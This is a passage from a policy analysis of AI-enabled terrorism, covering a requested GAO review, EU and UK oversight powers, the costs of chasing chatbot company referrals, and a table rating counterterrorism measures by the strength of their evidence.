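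Pfluger's letter asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to review how AI has changed extremists' ability to carry out terrorist activities, how it has changed the work of federal agencies, and how those agencies cooperate with technology companies. GAO accepted the request but told MeriTalk that it was waiting for staff to finish other work. The review could be more informative than the separate covert chatbot tests that GAO published in November, because Pfluger asked what difference AI has made to the people who use it, whereas the tests showed what chatbots would supply.

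The EU's AI Office has the strongest powers in Europe. It can compel developers to give it access to their models, and they face large fines. But the AI Act's code of practice does not list terrorism separately, so it does not clearly cover help with an ordinary bomb or gun attack. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models for criminal misuse, also without naming terrorism.

The EU and Britain both have stricter rules on propaganda. Platforms in the EU must remove terrorist content within an hour of an official order, and Britain's Online Safety Act also requires platforms to remove it. These laws cover material that people share online, where extremists' use of AI is easiest to see, but not a chatbot's private answer to a question about a captured weapon.

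### Time and money for other counterterrorism

In an article for the Combating Terrorism Center, Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin object that money and attention spent on AI-enabled terrorism can't be spent on other counterterrorism. They add that hostile states and organized criminals may pose much greater risks with AI than terrorists do. They also warn of an "availability cascade", in which people come to believe in a danger because they keep hearing about it, and officials then feel obliged to act.

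When the same investigators handle both tips from relatives and referrals from chatbot companies, following up the referrals leaves less time for the tips. Suppose ten investigators can each follow up 30 reports a year. If they spend the year on tips, and one in four concerns a real plot, they will find 75 plots. If they spend it on referrals instead, and one in twelve is real, they will find 25.

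Brobst's article can serve as a reply to the sceptics, though it wasn't written as one. Like them, he is impatient with the fixation on exotic weapons, but he concludes that companies should pay more attention to AI's role in conventional attacks, which already kill thousands of people a year. Juelich's study also weakens the claim that the threat is largely hypothetical.

The objection applies to some measures more than others. A classified center would need analysts who already have other work, but a developer can test its own model without taking investigators away from the police. Tips from families, defection programmes and controls on chemicals are useful whether or not a plotter has used a chatbot, so the case for funding them does not depend on how much AI matters.

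| Bottleneck | Measure | Strength of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical skill in organized groups | Safeguards that withstand trained users | Good on the problem, none on the effect |
| Technical skill in cells and lone actors | Testing for terrorist misuse before release | Good at finding gaps, effect on attacks unknown |
| Staying undetected | Tips from family and the public | Strong |
| Staying undetected | Sharing between companies and governments | Weak; the main proposals are untried |
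| Materials for explosives | Sales limits and reports by sellers | Moderate, mostly individual cases |
| Materials for biological weapons | Screening of DNA orders | Sound in principle, poor results in a 2024 test |
| Keeping skilled members | Defection programmes | Valuable for intelligence, effect on groups uncertain |
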